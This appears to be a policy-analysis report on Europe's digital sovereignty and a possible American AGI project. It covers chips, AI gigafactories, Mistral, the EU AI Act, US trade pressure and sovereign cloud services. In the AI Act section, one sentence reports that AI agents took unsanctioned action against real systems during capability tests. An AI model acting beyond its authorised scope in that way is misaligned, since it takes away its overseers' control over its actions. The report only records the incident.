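Nine days before the order against Anthropic, the Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists four parts:

- The Chips Act 2.0, a proposed law to support the design and manufacture of advanced chips. It would also limit the time for granting permits to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026).
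- The Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed law to expand data centre capacity and reserve some sensitive government cloud contracts for European providers.
- A strategy for open-source software, which anyone may use and modify.
- A plan for using AI and other digital technology in the energy system.

The two laws need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Most of the money in the package is investment the Commission hopes to attract. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists an extra €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing sites. The first Chips Act is a reason for caution. It aimed to give Europe 20 per cent of world chip manufacturing by 2030, but ECFR reports that the EU's auditors expect about 11 per cent.

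The German Marshall Fund newsletter *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* compares the package with earlier Western measures against Huawei, but says Europe's main concern is now being cut off by the United States. It adds that Trump will have left office before many of the protections take effect. Parliament debated the package on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, told members that Europe must secure its digital independence, according to AK Europa (2026).

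### From €200 billion to €1 billion

The computing plan predates the package. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, an initiative to raise €200 billion for AI. According to ECFR, private investors had pledged to provide €150 billion of that by 2030, and the EU was to provide the rest. The Commission set aside €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", data centres big enough to train frontier models. The EU already has a network of smaller public "AI factories", but the Council of the EU says the processors in even the most advanced of them are suited to "mainly middle-range AI models".

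On 30 July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum size at 75,000 advanced AI chips for each of four sites and 100,000 for each of three larger ones. If consortia build all seven, the sites will have at least 600,000 chips in total.

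Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running instead of paying for construction directly. This promise should help the site's builders raise money. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) says that the EU will buy time worth at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that participating states must at least match this. If they only match it, public buyers will cover about a third of that cost. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports a limit of €500 million in EU money for each smaller site and €1 billion for each larger one, or €5 billion for all seven.

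| Amount | What it covers | How firm it was in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | The whole of InvestAI | A target, three quarters of it private money |
| €30 billion | The gigafactories | A target, about two thirds of it private money |
| €10 billion | Public purchases of computing time | A ceiling for EU and national money together |
| €5 billion | The EU's part of those purchases | €4 billion depended on the EU budget after 2027 |
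| €1 billion | The EU's purchases in the first phase | Committed, with states due to add at least as much |

Five American technology companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. That is about 20 times the €30 billion target, as The Decoder pointed out, and the Europeans would spend theirs over several years. The comparison is a little unfair because the American companies build all over the world, including in Europe, and for many purposes besides training new models. But even a tenth of their 2026 spending would be twice the whole European plan.

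The timetable has slipped too. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had received none and had extended the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline proves little, because bidders for large contracts rarely submit early. The next delay is more telling: on 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit the money.

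In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU promised winners in early 2027 and working sites within 18 months of that. The first site could open in the second half of 2028, or earlier if a consortium builds faster than it has to. A government that expects AGI before the sites open can't treat the gigafactories as an alternative to an American project.

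The sites will also depend on American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent for hardware with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The tender allows hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) to become anchor customers, the large early buyers that make a site financially viable. Open Future found that the services these companies sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. Bidders must explain how they will attract a wider range of customers over time, but at first part of a gigafactory could just host compute for American firms.

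### What Mistral can do

The strongest European model developer is Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023. Mistral released a preview of Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights at the end of the month. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the preview was the best model from outside the United States and China but scored below open-weight models from four Chinese companies.

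Three more weeks of training made Mistral's Large 4 much better at coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run software, its score rose from 28 to 41 per cent, level with the best Chinese open-weight model. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. Large 4 improved less on a broader index of nine tests, where Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the preview 25 points and the finished model 26. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, people preferred the code of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to that of Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases.

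Mistral did well given its resources. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. One of the larger gigafactories would have at least 25 times as many. It is uncertain whether that much compute would let Mistral close the gap with the American developers, who will also have far more by 2028.

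Other European developers have mostly chosen different markets. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) describes Germany's Aleph Alpha as focused on governments and regulated industries, and Helsing as a defence company. Switzerland, outside the EU, has Apertus, a model with open training data.

Mistral is only partly independent of the United States. It is most dependent for its chips. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* describes a loan for a data centre near Paris that Mistral will fill with Nvidia hardware, and no European company makes a comparable chip. Mistral's funding comes from a wider mix of countries. Samsung of South Korea led the €3 billion round in September 2026, together with an EU-backed fund and an American investment firm. The French Tech Journal (2026) lists ASML, the French state bank Bpifrance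 and Luxembourg among the other investors, as well as Nvidia, Salesforce and several American venture capital funds. Microsoft is both an investor and a source of revenue, having agreed to fund some of Mistral's computing capacity.

American shareholders and customers could embarrass Mistral by leaving, but they could not switch off a model that others have already downloaded. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care now ask above all for "business continuity". Large 4 can provide that, and by the formula in the first section, such a fallback should make European governments more willing to accept a junior place in an American project, because it reduces the harm from a cut-off without replacing American AI. But if Washington blocked sales of Nvidia chips to Europe, Mistral would struggle to train a competitive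 successor.

### How member states differ

France wants the most autonomy. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, Macron said that Europe refused to be a "vassal" of American or Chinese technology companies, and he has pressed for public bodies to prefer European suppliers. France has its own nuclear weapons and no large American garrison, so it risks less than its neighbours by annoying Washington. It is more open to foreign money, and much of the €109 billion of AI investment that Macron announced in February 2025 was from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield.

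Germany has moved towards the French position without adopting it. On the night he won the 2025 election, Friedrich Merz said that Europe should achieve independence from the United States "step by step". A year later, when EU leaders argued over a "Made in Europe" rule for public purchasing, he wanted a narrower rule than Macron did, with room for trading partners. Germany sells many cars and machines to Americans, hosts tens of thousands of American troops, and is buying F-35s to carry American nuclear bombs.

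The Dutch government has traditionally been among the friendliest to Washington, but in March 2025 the Dutch parliament passed a series of motions urging the government to rely less on American technology companies, including one calling for a cloud service under Dutch control. The Netherlands nevertheless joined Pax Silica in its own name.

The dispute over Greenland made it harder to tell where the Nordic countries stood on relying on the United States. Denmark had been a reliable supporter of the United States, but in 2025 its digital ministry began replacing Microsoft's office software. Denmark then ordered more F-35s. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined Pax Silica before the EU did. Sweden and Finland, along with Estonia and Latvia, were also among the governments that urged caution about favouring European goods, partly because small trading countries fear paying more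 for worse products.

In Poland and the Baltic states, fear of Russia usually outweighs irritation with Trump. During the Greenland dispute, Polish prime minister Donald Tusk ruled out sending soldiers to the island. This loyalty has not always brought better access to technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to Poland and the Baltic states, but not to France or Germany. Trump scrapped it before it took effect. Eastern governments can value American protection and still want European compute. Poland and its Baltic neighbours proposed a gigafactory of their own in 2025.

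These differences shrink when the EU offers to help pay for something. Eighteen member states have signed the joint procurement agreement for gigafactories, and Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists France, Germany, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Hungary among them. The differences widen when a policy might provoke Washington. In July 2025 every member state except Hungary voted for retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, but the EU suspended them after reaching its deal with Trump. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, defended the deal partly by saying it was also about security and Ukraine. ECFR also lists Europe's military dependence among the reasons the EU did not retaliate.

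### A fallback or something to bargain with

ECFR's plan opens with a scenario in which Trump signs an order in November 2026 allowing him to cut foreigners off from American digital services. In the scenario, Washington then holds up chips for the gigafactories until the EU relaxes its digital rules. The real order came five months earlier and had nothing to do with European rules. That supports ECFR's broader claim, originally based on Biden's chip rule, that a friendlier president would not remove the danger.

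The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) proposes that the EU build "just enough" capacity in space, chips, cloud computing and AI to keep the most critical parts of the state running. Farms, schools and hotels could continue using American products, and European suppliers would compete with American ones instead of replacing them. ECFR expects a hostile American reaction and would have the EU make concessions where necessary.

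The plan is weakest on the chips that matter most for AI. ECFR wants the new Chips Act to concentrate on mainstream chips, which European car makers and factories need in large numbers. These chips would reduce dependence on China, but nobody could train a frontier model on them. A European chip design industry would come after five to ten years, and until then "just enough" AI would still run on Nvidia hardware.

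Zach Meyers, research director at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, argues in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026) that the Commission's package concentrates on managing risk and contains little new money for chips and AI. He doubts that it will manage the risk very well, because protecting a small share of government cloud contracts would leave the rest of the economy exposed. Forcing companies to buy inferior European technology could also slow the growth that Europe needs to pay for better technology. Meyers approves of the Commission's decision to leave most private purchasing alone.

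Meyers (2026) would rather Europe made things that other countries cannot do without. In *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength*, he argues that the trouble is that "too few others depend on Europe". An American president who needed European technology would have to consider how Europe might respond before cutting off its access. In the formula's terms, ECFR mainly wants to raise *C*, so that a cut-off would hurt less, while Meyers wants to raise *p*, the chance that access lasts.

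ASML is the kind of company Meyers wants more of in Europe, yet the EU is not known to have threatened to withhold its machines during the tariff dispute or the June suspension. Washington has used ASML more successfully, persuading the Dutch government to restrict sales to China. One reason is that ASML's best machines contain light sources made in California. The other is that a government relying on American troops will hesitate to start a fight over chips. More companies like ASML would strengthen Europe's hand in negotiating a share of an American AGI project, but much less while Germany and Poland depend on the United States for their defence.

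## The EU AI Act and American pressure to loosen it

European governments have no frontier developer to match the American ones, but they can set conditions on what those developers sell to the EU's 450 million people. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and covers anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so every frontier model qualifies. If Washington offered EU countries a place in an AGI project, the Act might discourage the Americans, or Europe might be able to use it to bargain for better terms.

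### What the Act requires of developers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as it now stands. A "provider", the Act's word for a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the market, must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and show it to the authorities on request
- give other companies the information they need to build products on the model
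- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model's weights under a free licence can skip both kinds of documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

A model poses systemic risk, roughly, if it is capable enough to do large-scale damage. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though that threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. An AGI project would almost certainly exceed the EU threshold, since MacAskill's proposed limit on unauthorised training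 is 100 times as high.

The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and reduce the risks it poses to the EU. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, severe disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property or the environment.

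The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all this. It can demand documents, test a model itself, ask for the source code, and request that a provider restrict or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The European Commission's help desk for the Act describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice. The Commission also has few people for tougher measures. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

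| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety laws, originally due in August 2027 |

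The two delays come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that took effect on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the law did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

### How the Act would apply to an American AGI project

If the US government trained AGI in a classified laboratory and let only American agencies use it, none of the duties above would apply, because the project would put nothing on the EU market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Another exclusion would cover any output that American analysts sent to a European army, provided the army used it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

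The civilian benefits that would make membership attractive to allies could also bring the project under the Act. Suppose Germany joined and received the model for its hospitals as well as its army. A public authority can be a provider under the Act, and supplying a model free of charge can still count as putting it on the market if the supply is part of a commercial activity. Lawyers could argue over whether a government project is commercial, but it would be hard to argue that a hospital's use was exclusively for national security, as the Act's exemption requires.

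Even the exclusion for military use is not entirely clear. It refers to AI "systems", while the duties on developers concern "models", the components inside them. The Act does leave national security to the member states, whatever kind of body they entrust with it, and Germany might claim that it had entrusted the project with part of its defence. But Verfassungsblog has warned that national security is hard to separate from public security, which EU law treats differently. A founding treaty would have to settle these questions, or the EU would have to amend the Act.

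If an American company built AGI and sold access to it in Europe, it would have all the duties on release: to document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty would extend to the company's data centres in the United States. The AI Office could ask to test the model, and the whole company's turnover would count in setting any fine.

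How the Act applies before a model's release is less certain. The European Commission expects developers to notify it while a model is still in development, but most other duties begin when the model reaches the market. A company might keep its strongest model for its own use. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, so running such a model in a European office could trigger the duties. But if the company ran it only in the United States, to speed up its own research, the Act would probably not apply until the company used the model to serve European customers.

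| Stage | Classified government project with no European sales | Company that sells its models in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing in the United States | No duties | Notification once the company knows the model will cross the threshold |
| Internal use in the United States only | No duties | Probably no further duties |
| Use by a European army | Exempt if exclusively military | The army's use is exempt, but the company keeps its duties for a model on general sale |
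| Sale to European businesses | Does not arise | All duties, with testing by the AI Office and possible fines |

The gap in the Act's coverage before release could be large. If AI systems began to automate AI research inside one American company, the most dangerous period might be over before the company sold anything. Smaller incidents have already happened. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2026 two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems during capability tests. A developer whose model was not yet on sale in Europe would probably have no duty to report such an incident to Brussels.

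### How American developers responded

The Act describes the duties only briefly, so the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did Mistral. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign any of it, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the Act.

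American companies had withheld AI products from Europe before these duties began. In 2024 Meta kept its Llama models that handle images out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment after a dispute over the use of personal data for training. Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones the same year and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest technology platforms. Clear cases of a company withholding a frontier model because of the AI Act are hard to find, and even Europe's long wait for Mythos had other causes.

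### American pressure in 2025 and 2026

Vice-President JD Vance opened the campaign at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The same month, Trump ordered trade officials to scrutinise European taxes on digital services, the DMA, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle content. In April the American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the draft code of practice. This was one of the few times American officials formally complained about the rules for frontier models.

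The trade deal of July 2025 did not change the AI Act. In the August joint statement, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU's only specific concession on internet regulation was a promise not to introduce network usage fees, which telecom companies had wanted to charge services such as Netflix. Four days later, Trump threatened extra tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. He did not single out the EU, but the threat linked European platform rules to the supply of AI hardware.

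Lutnick met EU trade ministers in Brussels on 24 November 2025 and suggested that the United States would lower its 50 per cent tariffs on steel and aluminium only if the EU softened its digital rules. The law firm Steptoe reports that the EU regarded this as a violation of the July deal. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DMA and DSA, from entering the United States. In March 2026 Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, urged Brussels to reopen talks on non-tariff barriers.

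The threats grew over the summer. Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs on EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American lawmakers asked Trump on 21 July to investigate the DMA and DSA under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the government impose tariffs in response to foreign policies it finds to be an unfair burden on American commerce.

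Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation on 24 July (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). A trade consultant quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) said such retaliation could fall mostly on European exporters that have nothing to do with technology. Lutnick's steel offer similarly gives European steelmakers a reason to lobby against rules for Google.

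In October, *Politico* reported that Washington had again warned that it would not lower tariffs on steel and some other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission had passed the warning on to member states (*Politico*, quoted in Penfrat, 2026).

### What Europe changed, and for whom

The dates and contents of the Digital Omnibus on AI suggest that it was not a concession to Trump. The Commission proposed it five days before Lutnick made his offer in Brussels. It mainly benefits companies that use AI for tasks such as hiring or build it into regulated products, and many of these companies are European. It kept the duties that fall most heavily on American frontier developers. It also added two bans, one on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent and one on AI that produces sexual images of children.

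European companies and governments had been asking for a delay for months. In July 2025 more than 40 companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, wanted to pause the next stage of the high-risk rules. France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to those rules the day before the Commission made its proposal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives practical reasons for the delay, mainly that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

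American pressure may still have strengthened the case inside the Commission for a delay. But Europeans would probably have obtained one without it, and even Mistral and ASML did not get the pause they wanted for general-purpose models. The promise on network fees is a better example of a concession to Washington, though an easy one, since many EU governments already disliked the idea. The Google fine suggests that the Commission was still willing to enforce the DMA, Washington's main target, a year after the trade deal.

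### An obstacle to membership or something to trade

Leicht thinks Europe's attempt to regulate frontier developers has done it more harm than good. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, European rules for foreign technology companies once worked because few politicians paid attention to them, but politicians now do, and enforcement against American developers is politically fragile. He thinks countries without a frontier developer would do better to govern how people use AI, and that their pursuit of sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery".

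There is little sign so far that the AI Act has shut Europe out. The EU joined Pax Silica without giving up its regulatory autonomy, most American developers signed the code, and ENISA received models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But these arrangements were looser than membership of an AGI project would be. American security officials would hardly want the AI Office to have a legal right to request the source code of their most sensitive system. They could also choose partners that make fewer demands. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

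That finding also shows what Europe could offer in a negotiation, since no other government in the study has a binding duty of this kind to trade away. How much American developers would gain from its removal depends partly on whether they can confine compliance to Europe. Christoph (2026), as reported by Schwab and colleagues, argues that they often can, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. But Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate European version would cost more than following the code worldwide. This argument is more convincing for safeguards built in during training than for incident reports or copyright policies.

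Developers also want European revenue, which gives the EU leverage whatever happens elsewhere. But if the AI Office forced a leading model off the market, it would hurt European users, who would lose the model as they did in June 2026, this time through their own government's decision. The threat of removal is credible when a model is plainly dangerous, and would be more credible in other cases if European companies had a good substitute.

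The Act might help Europe obtain access as well as restrict it. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that in May the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to their latest models. The Commission's power to demand access for evaluations began on 2 August, shortly before ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 became public. The talks were already months old by then, so the new power may have made no difference. The power also covers only checks for risks and compliance, and would not entitle a European ministry to use a model for its own work.

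So far Washington has offered lower steel tariffs in return for weaker platform rules, while the EU has asked for guaranteed access to chips and models. A narrower deal might suit both better, with the EU accepting the results of American safety tests, perhaps with European testers taking part, in return for guaranteed access. Steptoe reports that after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Trump administration began exploring ways to coordinate with the EU on AI safety, including vetting new models.

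Such an offer would be worth most while private companies lead American AI development and need foreign customers to pay for it. A government project funded by Congress would have less need for European sales, and if it built AGI in secret and sold nothing in Europe, the Act would give the EU almost no leverage over it.

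## Sovereign cloud services from American providers

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to reduce the power a foreign government or parent company has over the data or the operation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell such services to European governments that want American technology but fear what Washington could do with it. Some of the terms go further than anything the EU obtained when it joined Pax Silica. Developers run AI models in the same kind of data centre, so an access guarantee for AGI could contain similar terms.

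### Disclosure and disconnection

Meyers puts the three companies' combined share of the European cloud market at about 70 per cent. European providers had nearly 30 per cent in 2017 and have about half that today. Governments that depend on the American companies worry that Washington could read their data or stop their service. Different American laws create these two risks, and protection against one may not protect against the other.

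Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails stored in Dublin. The act requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider can challenge it in court.

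In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French consent. Testifying under oath, he said he could not, but that it had never happened. His answer caused an outcry in France, though any American cloud company would have had to say much the same.

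The best-known case of disconnection involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". Both accounts can be true, because Khan's email was only one part of the court's service. Microsoft did not say who had closed the account. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

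Khan's case arose from sanctions law, not the CLOUD Act. Under such law, a provider may have to stop serving a customer even if it cannot read any of its customers' data.

### From local storage to disconnected operation

The simplest protection is to keep the data in Europe. Microsoft finished its "EU Data Boundary" to do this in February 2025. It helps customers comply with European privacy law, but it does little against the CLOUD Act, whose reach depends on who controls the data, not where it is stored.

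A provider can also have local staff oversee remote access. Under Microsoft's Data Guardian scheme, employees living in Europe approve and monitor any such access by Microsoft engineers elsewhere, and a tamper-evident log records it. This makes secret access harder, but these employees still work for Microsoft, and the software still comes from the United States.

Customer-held encryption keys are a stronger protection for stored data. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems has offered a version of Google's cloud in which T-Systems manages the keys outside Google's control. If an American court ordered Google to hand over a customer's files, the court would get scrambled text. But a computer has to decrypt data to work on them, including every question a user puts to an AI model. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, an issue brief by the International Center for Law and Economics, notes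 that some chips can shield data during processing, but that researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly defeated these shields. Holding the keys also doesn't keep a service running.

Amazon has gone further by setting up a separate European company. Its European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with German legal entities, staff living in the EU, and its own billing and user accounts. Amazon says the service could keep operating if it lost contact with the rest of the world, and that its European staff have access to a copy of the source code. But Amazon still owns all of it, so if the US government ordered Amazon to shut the service down, the German managers would have to either comply with their owner or defy it to keep serving their customers.

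Microsoft and Google have also licensed their software to operators that Europeans own. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in French data centres. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which does the same with Google's. In Germany, the software company SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud offers Microsoft's services to public authorities. Microsoft and Google do not run these services, so they cannot directly close a customer's account. They can stop supplying updates, however, and cloud software soon becomes dangerous to use without security updates.

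European ownership does not put data entirely beyond foreign courts either. ICLE describes a case in which an Ontario court ordered OVH, a French cloud provider, to produce subscriber data held in France and other countries because OVH had a "virtual presence" in Canada. OVH has appealed. An operator that sold only to the French state would be harder to reach this way, but it would have fewer customers to share its costs.

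The strongest arrangement is disconnected operation, in which the customer runs the provider's software on machines with no link to the internet or the provider. BWI, which provides IT for the German armed forces, ordered such a system from Google in 2025. Google has also made its Gemini models available for disconnected systems, so some foreign customers can already run a proprietary American model that the developer cannot switch off remotely. The United States still controls the supply of new models and replacement chips and, through export law, the right to use them.

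### French certification and the four European levels

France certifies cloud providers under its SecNumCloud standard, and sensitive state data must be kept on services that meet it or an equivalent. Providers must have their headquarters in the EU and store and administer customer data there. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 per cent of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together no more than 39 per cent. The rules do not ban American software. S3NS earned the certificate in December 2025, while Bleu was still working towards it.

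The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would extend ideas from SecNumCloud to the whole EU, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The Act's four "assurance levels" would apply to cloud services that public bodies buy. The conditions in the table come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The last column is an inference from those conditions, since no auditor has applied them yet.

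| Level | Main conditions | American offers likely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, with data and equipment there unless the customer asks otherwise; foreign owners allowed | Most services that the three companies run from European data centres |
| 2 | Outside audit; staff and support in the EU; a foreign owner must be unable to reach customer data, disrupt the service or impose its government's sanctions | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, if auditors accept that it is separate enough |
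| 3 | Staff must be EU citizens; no foreign control unless the Commission has recognised the owner's country | Bleu, S3NS and Delos; Amazon's service only if the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider, with no exceptions, and none over how its software develops | None |

Even level 1 excludes foreign-controlled companies whose home country requires them to report software flaws to its authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. China has had such a rule since 2021, so the condition can exclude Chinese providers without naming them.

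Under the Commission's guidance for auditors, joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify, which favours the French and German operators at level 3. But auditors are also meant to look for control through very long supply agreements, and Bleu and S3NS could not do business without their American licences. At level 4, their American software would disqualify them. Level 4 does not cover hardware, so a provider could use Nvidia chips and still pass. Meyers attributes this omission to the Commission's experience when it tried to buy its own sovereign cloud services and found that no European company could offer one free of foreign-controlled hardware.

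Whether the Commission would recognise the United States for level 3 is uncertain. Meyers thought it probably would. ICLE points out that the country would have to meet every condition, including having no measures that impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies". The order against Anthropic nine days after the proposal was such a measure. ICLE's reading fits the text better, but the Commission would decide and could be lenient for the sake of trade. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) adds that the Commission could adjust the criteria every 18 months and that, because of the CLOUD Act, some people doubt an American company could pass a level 3 audit at all.

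Most government work would stay at level 1. The Commission expects levels 3 and 4 to cover about a tenth of public-sector uses. Public bodies could also ignore a higher level if no adequate service existed or if the cost was disproportionate, a term that Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes the proposal does not define. ICLE thinks the bill's upper levels shut out allies for little benefit, while *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso 2026) argues that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce reliance on foreign providers.

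None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the bill as in progress on 18 November, by which time the Parliament had a draft report. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that telecom operators worry the rules could become compulsory for private companies that run critical services. In June DigiconAsia reported that negotiations were expected to take 18 to 24 months, which would mean agreement between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

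### Cloud terms as AGI terms

The bill would apply to AI as well as to storage and office software. According to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the bill's definition of cloud services includes AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely. A ministry that used an American AGI over the internet would therefore have to choose a service at the required level. An ally negotiating access to AGI could ask for similar protections by treaty or contract.

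| Protection in the cloud | Equivalent for AGI | What the United States could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data and staff in Europe | A model hosted in an allied data centre | Order the supplier to disable or withdraw it |
| A backup of the provider's code in a third country | Model weights in escrow | Forbid the deposit, or stop later ones |
| A promise to fight a suspension order in court | Notice before suspension | Skip the notice in an emergency |
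| Disconnected operation | A right to keep running an installed model, and the means to do it | Withhold newer models and replacement chips |

A locally hosted model would make the ally harder to ignore, because its own police could guard the building. But the developer would probably encrypt the weights to prevent theft, and could make the model stop working without a new key every few days. The ally would then have the machines but still depend on permission to use the model, so it would need to know who issued the keys and whether the model could run without new ones.

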